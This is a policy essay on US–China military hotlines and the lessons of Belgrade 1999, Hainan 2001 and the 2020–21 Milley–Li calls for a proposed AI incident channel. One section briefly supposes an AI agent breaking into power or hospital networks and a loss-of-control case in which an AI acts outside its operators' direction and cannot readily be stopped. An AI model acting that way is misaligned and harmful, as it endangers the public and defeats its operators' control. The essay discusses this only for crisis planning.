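# What the US–China Military Hotline Record Means for an AI Incident Channel

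## The crisis links between Washington and Beijing and the idea of an AI incident channel

The United States and China have several standing ways to reach each other in an emergency. Their leaders have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries have had a secure one since 2008. Under a 1998 agreement, naval and air officers from the two countries also meet to discuss safety at sea. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to add a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

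A crisis channel, commonly called a hotline, is an agreed way for two governments to reach each other quickly in an emergency. In several confrontations since 1999, Beijing either did not answer American officials' calls or refused them. An AI channel could fail in the same way, and the earlier cases help show what would have to be different.

### What a crisis channel is for

A government that sees something alarming, such as an unfamiliar aircraft near its coast, has to guess what happened and whether the other side meant it. The other side can use a crisis channel to supply the facts and state its intent. A government that expects an explanation within the hour also has a reason to wait rather than act on its guess. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the American working paper that led to the first hotline warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid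 and disproportionate response". Strategists of the period, including Thomas Schelling, also saw a use for such a channel in wartime, when the two sides would need a way to agree on limits to the fighting and to stop it.

That first hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through diplomatic channels that delayed some messages by many hours. Washington and Moscow signed the agreement to create it on 20 June 1963. The line carried typed text rather than speech because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments wanted their leaders to read carefully before replying and not rely on rapid translation.

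It is hard to tell how well hotlines work, because governments classify most of the messages and, as Ruhl (2024) points out in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, nobody can know what would have happened without one. Washington and Moscow have never published an official list of the times they used theirs. The June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is an exception, because historians can now read the twenty or so messages sent over the line, which give mixed evidence. President Johnson used the hotline to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire. At the most dangerous moment, Kosygin used it to threaten military action, and Johnson responded by ordering the US 6th Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis then eased, at least partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights. Miller concludes that a hotline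 is only a conduit, which leaders can use to calm a crisis or to inflame it, and he notes that nobody used this one in the weeks of rising tension before the war.

The evidence on the US–China links is even thinner. Much of it comes from American officials describing calls that went badly. Refused calls make news when the Pentagon complains about them, but a call that resolved a problem may never become public. Ruhl cites one publicly known success, a call over the defence link that reportedly helped calm a war scare in 2020. Even a successful call is weak evidence that the link made a difference, since two governments on good enough terms to talk might have settled the matter anyway. The cases are therefore better evidence of where calls broke down than of what a completed call would have changed.

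### The links that exist

The leaders' hotline is the most senior link, connecting the US president and the Chinese leader. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan agreed on it in April 1998, and Albright said it would help leaders communicate "rapidly, directly and candidly" (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026). Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin inaugurated it in May, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). The Arms Control Association puts the start in June, during Clinton's visit to China, but the first call came earlier. On Memorial Day, in late May, the two men spoke for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons (Christian Science Monitor, *Clinton to China*, 1998). It was an easy first test because India had caused the trouble and neither leader had to answer for it.

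The US Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), formally the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, on 19 January 1998. It sets up regular meetings rather than a phone line. An admiral or general leads each delegation, which also includes defence and foreign ministry staff and officers who serve at sea. The delegations meet once a year for two or three days, can set up working groups of specialists, and can call a special meeting about a specific concern if both sides agree. Both sides keep the details private so that people can speak freely. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to take an urgent call, so it matters here mainly as a way for specialists to get to know one another. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren,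 draws on the MMCA in proposing a standing dialogue about AI.

The third link is the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), a secure line between the two defence establishments. The Pentagon announced the agreement on 29 February 2008, after years of talks (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). The line has also carried video since 2015. The American callers are usually the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, and they ask for their Chinese counterparts.

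However, the two defence chiefs have different powers despite their matching titles. The American secretary is directly below the president in the chain of command. The Chinese minister mostly conducts military diplomacy and has no real decision-making power, according to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* (2024). Dong Jun, the minister at that time, did not have a seat on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

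Freeman and McFarland's list ends with two smaller arrangements, a cybercrime hotline set up in 2016 and a working group on crisis communications set up in 2020.

### What an AI incident would look like

An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, endangering people or property enough to need an urgent response. This definition is close to the one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their definition also requires that the response be large-scale, and it excludes gradual problems, such as a model whose performance degrades over months.

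The clearest example of an AI incident is a malfunctioning military system. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system losing contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. Chinese officers watching it approach could mistake it for an attack or a probe, and the Pentagon would want to tell them quickly that nobody had ordered the approach.

The two governments would need a different conversation if criminals stole a copy of a leading AI model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power could run the model, and copies might spread across networks in both countries. The useful message at this point would be a technical warning about which model was stolen, what it can do, and how to recognise it in use, since there would not yet be an attack for anyone to disown.

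An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself, might also break into power or hospital networks in several countries. The victims might trace the traffic to a data centre in China or the United States and still not know who was responsible. A government may have sent the agent, criminals may have hijacked it, or it may be a case of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily stop it. Elmgren and Koh would leave clearly adversarial attacks by a state to mechanisms other than an AI channel. That limit is sensible in principle, but in the first hours of such an attack nobody may know whether a state directed it.

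For all of these, Elmgren and Koh have in mind a notification, which is a voluntary, factual message to the other government that an incident has happened or may spread. They avoid the word "reporting" because it suggests a regulator.

### One call, step by step

If Washington used the DTL in the case of the stray swarm, American officials would first have to decide whether the event warrants a call, who should make it and what the caller may disclose. Working this out during the incident would delay the call. Walker and Wehsener (2022), in *To the Point of Failure*, advise governments to settle those questions in advance, all the way down the chain of command.

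The DTL is much slower than the red telephone in films. According to AP's *It just rang* (2023), one capital asks the other for a call between named officials over encrypted lines. The agreement allows 48 hours or more for a response, although it does not prevent the two from talking immediately.

The request then needs clearance in Beijing. According to China Brief, each stage of the process needs bureaucratic approval: notification, agreement to talk, scheduling and the discussion itself. Freeman and McFarland write that no one in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has consulted and decided on a response, which may take days. A junior official who spoke sooner would risk a charge of foreign influence. The swarm is still moving while Washington waits for a reply.

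If the leadership agrees, technicians connect the line and the two sides speak through interpreters. Interpretation slows any call, and it could also introduce errors in a call about an AI incident. The caller has to explain what the AI systems were doing, what they may do next and whether anyone can still switch them off. Elmgren and Koh observe that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, so the interpreter would have to improvise some of the vocabulary.

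The last step is the reply, which has to come from someone authorized to give it. A promise to hold fire requires a person with command authority or a direct line to one. An acknowledgement, which confirms receipt of a message without taking a position on its content, requires much less authority and would at least let the Pentagon know that its explanation had arrived. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based hotline with a built-in way to acknowledge receipt, so that a lower-level official could offer some reassurance without committing the government to anything.

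### Five ways a call can fail

A call can break down at any of these steps, and from the caller's end there are five ways it can go wrong:

- The other side refuses the call. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his US counterpart, and his ministry confirmed the refusal in public.
- Nobody answers. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told AP. Officials from the two militaries did talk, some 24 hours later.
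- Someone answers without authority. David Sedney, who negotiated the DTL for the Pentagon, told AP that Chinese staff picked up test calls and accepted holiday greetings. On anything sensitive they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.
- Someone answers without knowledge of the facts. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin complained to Johnson that his information about a halt to Israeli operations in Syria was wrong, and Miller remarks that the president seemed at times either uninformed or dissembling. Walker and Wehsener give an example from inside one government. During the attacks of 11 September 2001 the North American air defence command asked three times for a civil aviation official to join a conference call. The one who eventually came on knew nothing of the emergency procedures and could not reach colleagues who might.
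- The call is impossible because one side has suspended the channel. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, after Seoul closed a jointly run industrial park, and picked up again only in January 2018, according to the Arms Control Association.

Broken equipment can stop a call too. Walker and Wehsener sort failures into four categories by cause. Three cover poor upkeep, accidents and hostile action such as jamming or hacking. The fourth is institutional, meaning the line works but people will not or cannot use it. They put Beijing's reluctance to pick up in this fourth category, and Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, likewise told AP that the equipment was not at fault. In an AI incident the equipment could fail, because an AI agent loose in communications networks could take down the line that officials needed to discuss it.

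The remedies also differ. Refusals and suspensions call for political insulation, arrangements that keep a channel open when the wider relationship breaks down. The staff Sedney described lacked pre-delegated authority, which is advance permission for a named official to answer, and to say certain things, without clearance from above. Ignorance of the facts calls for working-level technical contact, in which specialists below the political level who know the systems involved talk regularly.

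An unanswered call is the hardest to diagnose because Washington hears the same silence whatever the cause. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief, writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve and exert pressure. Freeman and McFarland also see Chinese leaders using crises for advantage, but they attribute part of the delay to officials who cannot speak until their superiors have settled on a response. Both explanations could apply to the same call. A duty officer authorized in advance to respond could end a silence caused by waiting for clearance, but not one the leadership had chosen.

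## Belgrade 1999 and Hainan 2001: urgent calls that went unanswered

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it was a mistake. President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, with whom he had inaugurated the leaders' hotline a year earlier. Jiang refused the call for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland, and suspended contacts between the two militaries. Clinton and Jiang spoke on 14 May.

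American diplomats recognised the pattern two years later, when a US Navy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, an island off China's south coast. Jim Moriarty, then political counsellor at the US embassy in Beijing, was among those trying to reach Chinese officials. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, he recalls that the three-day wait for a response was "eerily similar" to the one after Belgrade. He says that both times the Chinese side waited to respond until its leaders had decided what to do.

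### From the collision to the crew's release

The plane was an EP-3, a slow propeller aircraft that collects electronic signals. On the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, it was in international airspace about 70 miles off Hainan when an F-8 fighter shadowing it flew too close and the two collided. The fighter crashed into the sea and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at Lingshui, a Chinese naval air base on the island, and all 24 of its crew survived. Beijing has always maintained that the EP-3 turned into the fighter. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), written for members of Congress, concluded that Wang had probably misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the Americans.

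The crew got word out 15 or 20 minutes before landing, so Washington knew roughly what had happened almost at once. Admiral Dennis Blair, who then headed US Pacific Command, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that after that "things went into a black hole". The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to telephone the Foreign Ministry, but it was not accepting the embassy's calls.

Part of the trouble was that the collision happened on a weekend. In the ADST oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official for East Asia, describes trying to find someone to talk to. Nobody was in at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. The Americans heard later that Jiang and most of the senior leadership had been out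 of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan was changing planes in Nice, where China's ambassador to France told him the news.

The ministry finally received Prueher that evening, at seven according to Johnson and at about nine according to Prueher. He met Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister who spoke fluent English. Zhou told him that the Americans had invaded Chinese airspace, rammed a Chinese plane and landed without permission. Zhou demanded an apology and reparations, but Prueher rejected every point.

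Johnson adds that Prueher, a former navy pilot, asked Zhou for the fighter's position, speed and course and gave him the same data for the EP-3, but Zhou held to the version of events he had brought with him. "We wasted two days talking about whose fault it was," Prueher says. He changed his approach after Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had worked in the Clinton White House and happened to be in Beijing, told him that the Chinese would never admit fault. With the agreement of Secretary of State Colin Powell, Prueher dropped the question of fault and called the event a collision.

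The main steps, in Beijing time unless marked, were these:

| Date and time | Event | Time since collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April, 09:07 | The EP-3 and the F-8 collide | |
| 1 April, 09:33 | The EP-3 lands at Lingshui; a factual exchange could have begun here | 26 minutes |
| 1 April, 19:00–21:00 | Zhou receives Prueher | 10 to 12 hours |
| 1 April, about 22:00 | The Foreign Ministry announces the collision | 13 hours |
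| 3 April, about midnight | The US defence attaché sees the crew | 63 hours |
| 4 April | Jiang leaves for Latin America; that evening in Washington, Powell sends a letter to Vice Premier Qian Qichen | 3 days |
| 6 April | Qian replies, and officials close to the two presidents exchange drafts of a US letter | 5 days |
| 11 April | Prueher sends the final letter, and Beijing says the crew may leave | 10 days |
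| 12 April, morning | The crew flies out | 11 days |

The Chinese government was almost completely silent, but by 2 April it had told the embassy that all 24 crew members were safe, according to a White House briefing that day. Blair said the Americans had to ask for this information.

By 09:33 on the first morning, each side had facts the other wanted and could have shared them without knowing what caused the collision. Officers at Lingshui could see the EP-3 and count its crew. The Americans might have been able to help look for Wang. Nick Mellos, the EP-3's flight engineer, remembers seeing a parachute through the window, and Chinese officials also said that Wang had got out of his jet. China searched for 14 days with ships and aircraft and did not accept an American offer to join the search. The pilot of the second Chinese fighter had presumably already reported a position, so the American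 information might have added little. It would have been useful in the first few hours, when Wang might have been alive in the water.

### Whether anyone used the hotline

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after both incidents. This is at least close to true for 1999, when Clinton called and Jiang did not come to the phone, but neither Freeman and McFarland nor China Brief identifies the line Clinton's staff used.

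The accounts of 2001 contradict each other. The Wire China's *What happens when communication channels between the presidents of the two most* (2021), citing President George W. Bush's memoir, describes around 12 attempts to call Jiang over "several agonizing days". An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* gives the same number. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China at the time, also remembers White House frustration that neither Jiang nor his foreign and defence ministers would get on the phone.

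In CNN's *Bush Relaxes at End of U.S.-China Standoff* (2001), broadcast two days after the crew left China, a presenter asked a White House correspondent whether Bush had ever picked up the hotline. She answered that the two presidents had not spoken by phone at all. Bush had asked early on whether he should call, and his advisers thought he should not. "You can only play that card once," his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told him. Aides also worried that a call would turn an accident into a crisis. According to a Newsweek account carried by Digital Journal, Bush and his aides discussed the hotline and decided that a call would be premature.

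Bush may have changed his mind after the first days, and "no calls took place" could mean that none went through. Still, 12 attempts are hard to reconcile with his advisers' view that even one call would use up a valuable option. If China had ignored his calls, his aides had a motive to say he had chosen not to make them, while a memoir written years later could easily confuse the president's own calls with everyone else's. American officials below the president certainly failed to get through. The Foreign Ministry did not take the embassy's calls on the first day, and when Powell later tried to telephone Qian, he was told Qian was "not available".

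The Hainan case is therefore poor evidence about the hotline, though it is better evidence about lower levels of contact. Some of the hesitation also seems to have been American. Johnson says the Chinese resented Washington's early public statement about the landing and thought the matter belonged at a much higher level, perhaps between the presidents. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001), on 5 April, a reporter relayed the view that an early call from Powell to a Chinese counterpart might have kept the situation from escalating. Fleischer, the press secretary, replied that contacts had begun immediately.

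### How a decision moves upward in Beijing

Prueher explains the first day's silence by saying that Chinese officials want an agreed plan before they talk to anybody. To make such a plan, the leadership needed to know what had happened, and it had to rely on Hainan for that information.

Blair learned at a seminar in Beijing several years later that Hainan had sent up five reports, including separate ones from the navy, the army commander, the senior Communist Party official and the provincial governor. The reports all differed, and Beijing took a while to sort them out. Chinese participants at the seminar confirmed that officials had not worked out what to do. Blair commented that people in that position will probably not return calls.

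Communications within China were poor too. Ted Gong, an American consular officer sent to Hainan, recalls his Chinese counterparts saying that they had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know exactly what officials there were doing. Gong could reach top officials in Washington almost immediately.

The navy also had a reason to slant its report. On 28 December 2000, Washington had formally protested about dangerous interceptions. A few weeks before the collision, Blair had a second warning delivered to the Chinese military, but he never established whether it went higher than the officers who received it. If the navy had blamed Wang, Beijing would have learned that his unit had continued the dangerous interceptions despite a complaint. Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* reports that most analysts appear convinced that the military monopolised the critical information,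 especially about the cause of the collision and the EP-3's distress calls, and so limited what the Foreign Ministry could do.

The evidence that the Chinese military misled its own government is suggestive at best. Moriarty describes a meeting at which Prueher showed with his hands why the Chinese version was physically impossible. The diplomats in the front rows looked shocked, while the men behind them, whom Moriarty took for military officers, stared straight ahead. He was convinced the diplomats had just realised that the military had deceived them, but he was judging from their expressions. The Congressional Research Service found that Jiang and the Foreign Ministry had led China's response throughout. The Defence Ministry made no statement until 4 April, and that statement didn't demand an apology or an end to American flights. If the military affected the outcome, it probably did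 so through the information it supplied rather than by dictating policy.

The Foreign Ministry had little power. It assured the Americans that they could see the crew on the second day, but the officer in charge on Hainan turned them away, and they had to wait until late on the third day. Johnson concluded that the ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the military. Before the crisis, one of Jiang's aides had warned Prueher that the ministry would not always present his views to Jiang as he would want, and had named two men who could. Prueher had already met both for tea, and he used them during the negotiations.

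Johnson also believed that Jiang had not delegated the matter to anyone, so work virtually stopped when he left for Latin America on 4 April. He remembers progress resuming when Jiang came home around 9 April. But the Congressional Research Service says Jiang was not due back until 17 April, and that the apparent turning point was Powell's letter to Qian, who was travelling with Jiang. If Jiang kept to his schedule, the two governments settled the matter while he was abroad. His absence may have slowed things, but letters and drafts still reached Chinese leaders who would not talk by phone. A hint also reached Washington from Jiang, who remarked at a dinner in Chile that people who bump into each other in the street normally say "excuse me". Wilder's analysts told Bush that Jiang could accept something short of a formal apology.

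### The case for deliberate silence

China Brief interprets both cases differently, as calculated refusals that signalled displeasure. Beijing's aims in the Hainan crisis give this interpretation some support. Jiang's first public statement, on 3 April, demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its surveillance flights along China's coast. The Congressional Research Service records one interpretation that Beijing saw an opportunity to push the American military further from its shores. In his memoir, as quoted by The Wire China, Tang calls the apology "a political issue for history" and takes pride in having forced it out of Washington.

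The idea that Beijing used silence as pressure fits the later days of the crisis better than the first. Beijing's leverage came from holding 24 Americans, and refusing to answer the embassy on a Sunday morning added little to it. The ministry also broke the silence once it had something to say, urgently summoning Prueher at night. A government using silence as pressure would have had reason to continue it. Wilder saw other signs that Jiang wanted to contain the dispute. Censors quickly removed online posts calling for attacks on American diplomatic missions, which they had not done after the Belgrade bombing. Wilder thought Jiang needed a period of public mourning for Wang before he could settle, and that he put off the Americans in the meantime.

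The decision system therefore seems to better explain the first 10 to 12 hours, while bargaining and domestic politics seem to better explain much of the rest. However, most of the testimony is American, some of it is 25 years old, and Blair's account of the five reports is second-hand.

The delay after the Belgrade bombing is harder to attribute to China's decision system. Beijing did not have to wait for muddled reports from a distant province to learn that an American bomb had hit its embassy, and no Chinese commander had a mistake to hide. The leaders still had to agree on a response, which Moriarty thinks explains the delay. A call from Clinton would have forced Jiang to accept or reject an explanation before they had agreed. But Jiang also suspended military contacts, which shows that the leadership could act and chose to show anger. Belgrade resembles the open refusals of 2022 and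 2023 more than Hainan does.

### Military contact after the crisis

During the standoff, the Pentagon suggested that the MMCA, the 1998 maritime safety agreement, might provide a basis for talks. When the two sides met on 18 and 19 April to discuss the collision, Beijing rejected that basis, ruled out a military-to-military meeting and put its Foreign Ministry in charge. The Pentagon still led the American delegation.

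Washington then pulled back as well. Once the crew was home, Prueher says, control passed from Powell to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, whose envoy took a hard line over the return of the plane. Chinese officials had told Prueher privately that the EP-3 could fly out at the end of May, but it left in pieces on a Russian cargo aircraft, the last of them on 3 July. American surveillance flights may also have been a reason. They resumed on 7 May, and Beijing then ruled out a flight home, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology.

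Rumsfeld also put the Pentagon's contacts with the Chinese military under case-by-case review, and he did not visit China until October 2005. The restrictions were meant to deny China the benefits of normal relations after it had detained an American crew. They also gave officers on the two sides fewer chances to get to know each other, just after the collision had shown how little they could find out in an emergency. China, too, had restricted military contacts in anger after the Belgrade bombing.

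### What a duty official could have said

An official with narrow authority delegated in advance could have taken the embassy's call on the first morning. He could have confirmed that the message had arrived and, once the report from Lingshui came in, that the EP-3 was on the ground with 24 people alive. He could also have said that a Chinese pilot was missing, asked where the Americans had last seen him, and set a time for the next call. Jiang's government would still have decided whether to demand an apology and whom to blame.

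The conflicting reports from Hainan are a reason to keep such authority narrow. An official told to explain the collision would have had to pick one of five versions, and might have faced consequences for picking the wrong one. The number of people on the runway was much easier to check, and he could have reported that and marked anything else as unconfirmed. In an AI incident, comparable facts might be which system is involved and whether its operators can still stop it.

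Washington would have needed the same restraint. Blair made the first American public statements, about 18 hours after the collision. He said the fighter had bumped into the EP-3's wing, and he invited reporters to judge whether a large propeller plane flying straight or a nimble jet was responsible. He was probably right about the cause, but by then each government had publicly blamed the other.

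*Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, the letter that ended the standoff, said that the full picture was "still unclear". It expressed sorrow for Wang's death and for the landing without verbal clearance, and left the cause to be discussed at the April meeting. The two governments took ten days to reach this position on the cause, which a duty official could have started from in the first hour.

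A quicker answer would probably not have brought the crew home much sooner, because the argument over an apology was for the leaders to settle. Even a limited delegation of authority may be hard for Beijing to accept. Wilder says his Chinese contacts explain their leaders' refusal to talk in a crisis by telling him, "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play." Blair's hosts at the seminar did present a new system for managing crises. After Belgrade, though, Jiang himself refused the call, and a duty official could not have overruled him.

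## The Defense Telephone Link and the calls of October 2020 and January 2021

After the weekend collision near Hainan, the Pentagon wanted a military line that would work on any day of the week. DefenceTalk reported in 2005 that the United States argued the two armed forces had routine contacts but could not activate them "on five minutes notice" in a crisis or at a weekend. Washington had first proposed the link in 2003, and China was still considering it two years later. Presidents Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to the link in September 2007, according to Space War's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. It was China's first direct military phone line to another country.

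David Sedney signed the agreement in Shanghai for the Pentagon, and Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the Chinese defence ministry's foreign affairs office, signed for Beijing (Defense News, *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line*, 2009). Chinese officials described the line's purpose much as the Americans did. According to Xinhua's *China, US agree on military hotline* (2008), it would give defence and military leaders instant contact, especially in emergencies. Three days after the signing, a reporter asked Sedney whether the Pentagon now understood better how Chinese leaders made decisions, and he said it did not (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing with David Sedney from the Pentagon Briefing Room*, 2008).

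Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. He congratulated General Liang Guanglie on becoming defence minister, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

### The 48-hour rule

Most descriptions of the DTL mention 48 hours, but they differ on what the figure means. AP presents it as the time Beijing has to respond to a request. In a table of Chinese hotlines, China Brief lists a 48-hour response window as a weakness of the presidential line, and elsewhere it applies the window to hotlines in general.

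The 48-hour figure is the notice a side should give when it wants a call on the DTL. The two defence ministries wrote down the procedure in 2015, in an annex to an earlier memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. The annex, published by the USC US-China Institute, attributes the 48-hour rule to the 2008 agreement and allows either side to ask for a call without notice in a crisis. The evidence for a 48-hour rule on the leaders' line is much weaker, since China Brief credits its table only to the author's own research.

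The side that receives a request should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. The annex sets no shorter limit for a crisis, so even if the notice period is waived, Beijing could take most of a day to answer an urgent request and still follow the rules. The annex also sets a goal of completing the call within 48 hours of the proposal, which may explain AP's version. The whole procedure is voluntary.

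The side requesting a call names both officials, gives the reason, proposes a time and an alternative, and chooses voice, video or an ordinary non-secure line. If the two sides cannot agree on a time for those officials, either may propose someone more junior. This partly makes up for the lack of a duty official in 2001. However, the two sides would have to agree on the substitute during the crisis, and the annex does not authorize that person to say anything in particular.

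Calls have taken longer to arrange than the annex suggests. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019, described the process in a memo to the Senate. To use the secure line, his staff first had to send a request to the defence attaché's office at the embassy in Beijing, which passed it to the office of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that handles foreign contacts. Milley says in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders* that this took "days if not weeks" and that he had no other way of reaching the PLA.

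Pacific Forum (2022) reports that the two militaries used the link regularly but only for ordinary business. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, apparently nobody used it. Freeman and McFarland recount that the ship acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. The acknowledgement was of little use because the Chinese crew had taken the drone on purpose and knew what the Americans wanted. Supporters of the link usually cite two calls Milley held with General Li Zuocheng, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department.

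### The October call

In mid-October 2020, about three weeks before the US presidential election, senior Pentagon officials saw intelligence that China feared a surprise American attack. One source told Axios, in *Mark Milley's crisis*, that Beijing had combined bad intelligence with "wag the dog" theories, in which a president starts a war to win votes. Relations had been poor all summer, and each government had closed one of the other's consulates. Chinese scholars, officers and state media had been warning since August that Trump might provoke a crisis.

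Some American critics doubted that China's fear was real, and the Washington Times (2021) suggested that the intelligence merely reflected Chinese propaganda. The unclassified timeline attached to Milley's memo does consist largely of public and diplomatic statements, and he offered to discuss the underlying intelligence only in a closed session. But Axios's sources described intelligence about what Beijing was hearing from its own informants, not what it was telling the public. A Chinese military source also told the South China Morning Post (*China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction*) that the PLA believed Washington was trying to goad it into retaliating.

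Defense Secretary Mark Esper first responded at a lower level, through his policy office, which told the Chinese that the United States had no intention of attacking. The Americans involved thought the Chinese received the message well. Esper also postponed an exercise in Asia until after the election. On 22 October he told Milley to contact Li. On 26 October Milley's staff asked the embassy to arrange a call, and the generals spoke on 30 October.

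By then Beijing had already publicised the reassurance. On 29 October a PLA spokesperson said that Esper had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a military crisis. Freeman and McFarland also give some credit to unofficial contacts between the two countries, which had passed China's worries to the Pentagon. Milley's call repeated the reassurance, though it came from the most senior American officer and Li could ask him about it.

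Milley described the call under oath at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021). He summarised his message as "We are not going to attack you." Eight people sat in on the call with him, and he reported on it within 30 minutes of its end. He did not identify the line in his testimony, but according to his memo, all four of his conversations with Li, from December 2019 to January 2021, were video calls over the DTL.

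### The January call

On 3 November Milley's staff asked to hold another call on 18 November. The call did not take place, and Milley gives no reason. Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, and the PLA protested that month about American arms sales to Taiwan.

According to the South China Morning Post's source, the October call had not settled Beijing's fears, and an American admiral's unannounced visit to Taiwan made them worse. The PLA complained to American military attachés in Beijing and sent a messenger to the US consulate in Hong Kong. On 31 December, the PLA asked for a call with Milley on 8 or 15 January.

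The two sides confirmed the date of the second call on 4 January 2021, two days before the riot at the US Capitol, so the call was not arranged in response to it. Officials one level down held a preparatory call on the day of the riot. Milley, who now also had the riot to explain, told Li that the United States was "100 percent steady" but that "democracy can be sloppy sometimes", according to an account of Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* in the Washington Free Beacon's *Milley Promised To Warn Chinese About US Military Operations*.

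On 30 January American reports indicated that the PLA was lowering its readiness. The call may not have been the reason, because Trump had left office ten days earlier, which ended the supposed plot, and two senior American officials had dropped expected visits to Taiwan. Chinese analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post still thought the contacts had been useful. Tian Shichen, who directs a centre for military law in Beijing, said the calls helped both sides keep control of their front-line troops.

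### Why these calls went through

Beijing most likely answered because it wanted to hear what Milley had to say. Freeman and McFarland point out that China welcomed contact in 2020, when it thought an attack might be imminent, and refused it over the balloon in 2023, when it had no such fear. China Brief generalizes from such cases that Beijing answers when it fears escalation. Beijing also had little to gain from silence in October 2020. Nobody had died, there was no apology to demand, and Li could listen to a promise of restraint without conceding anything about blame. In January 2021, the Chinese side requested the call.

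The rule fits November less well. If the South China Morning Post's source is right, Beijing was still worried then, but the American request failed. The PLA may have been waiting to see who was in charge at the Pentagon. It had regarded Esper as a reliable counterpart, and he was out of office within a week of the request. The Americans may also have stopped pursuing the request during the change of secretary.

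The failed November request also makes it harder to attribute the successful calls to the two generals' acquaintance, since the same two men would have been talking. They had met in Beijing in August 2016, when Milley was army chief of staff, as a photograph published by Task & Purpose shows. Knowing each other probably made their conversations easier. But although they agreed in their first call, in December 2019, to talk every quarter, almost seven months passed between their second call and the one in October.

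Both sides also had time to prepare. Eight days passed between Esper's instruction and the first call, and another eight between the Chinese request and the second. The Americans spent some of that time preparing. Before requesting any call, Milley's staff agreed on his objectives with the defense secretary's China office, and when necessary they shared talking points with the State Department and US Indo-Pacific Command. The Chinese leadership also had time to decide what Li should say.

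The two calls are therefore good evidence that the DTL can carry a reassurance both governments have prepared for, but poor evidence of how it would work after a sudden accident. Milley did not have to investigate anything before telling Li that the United States would not attack, because he was describing his own government's intentions. After a collision like the one near Hainan, neither side may be ready to say anything so definite. If an AI system were outside its operators' control, even a true statement such as "We did not order this" could give Beijing little comfort, because the operators' intentions would no longer determine what the system did next.

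### The dispute over Milley's authority

American politicians learned of the calls in September 2021 from advance excerpts of *Peril*, which described them as secret. Senator Marco Rubio urged President Biden to dismiss Milley. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) wrote to the Pentagon that Milley's conduct, if the reports were true, was "at best insubordinate, and at worst treasonous". They demanded a list of participants and transcripts of both calls. Biden kept Milley in his post and, according to AP's *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict* (2021), said he had "great confidence" in him.

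Milley had more authority to make the calls than his critics supposed. The chairman commands no forces, but the Pentagon's annual written guidance on China called for regular contact with the PLA and listed him among the officials who should maintain it. Esper had ordered the October call. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who managed relations with China, told the South China Morning Post that Milley had followed protocol and was "fully within his authority". The calls were also hardly secret inside the government. Milley said 11 people were on the second call with him, and a CNN report carried by KVIA put the number at 15 on each.

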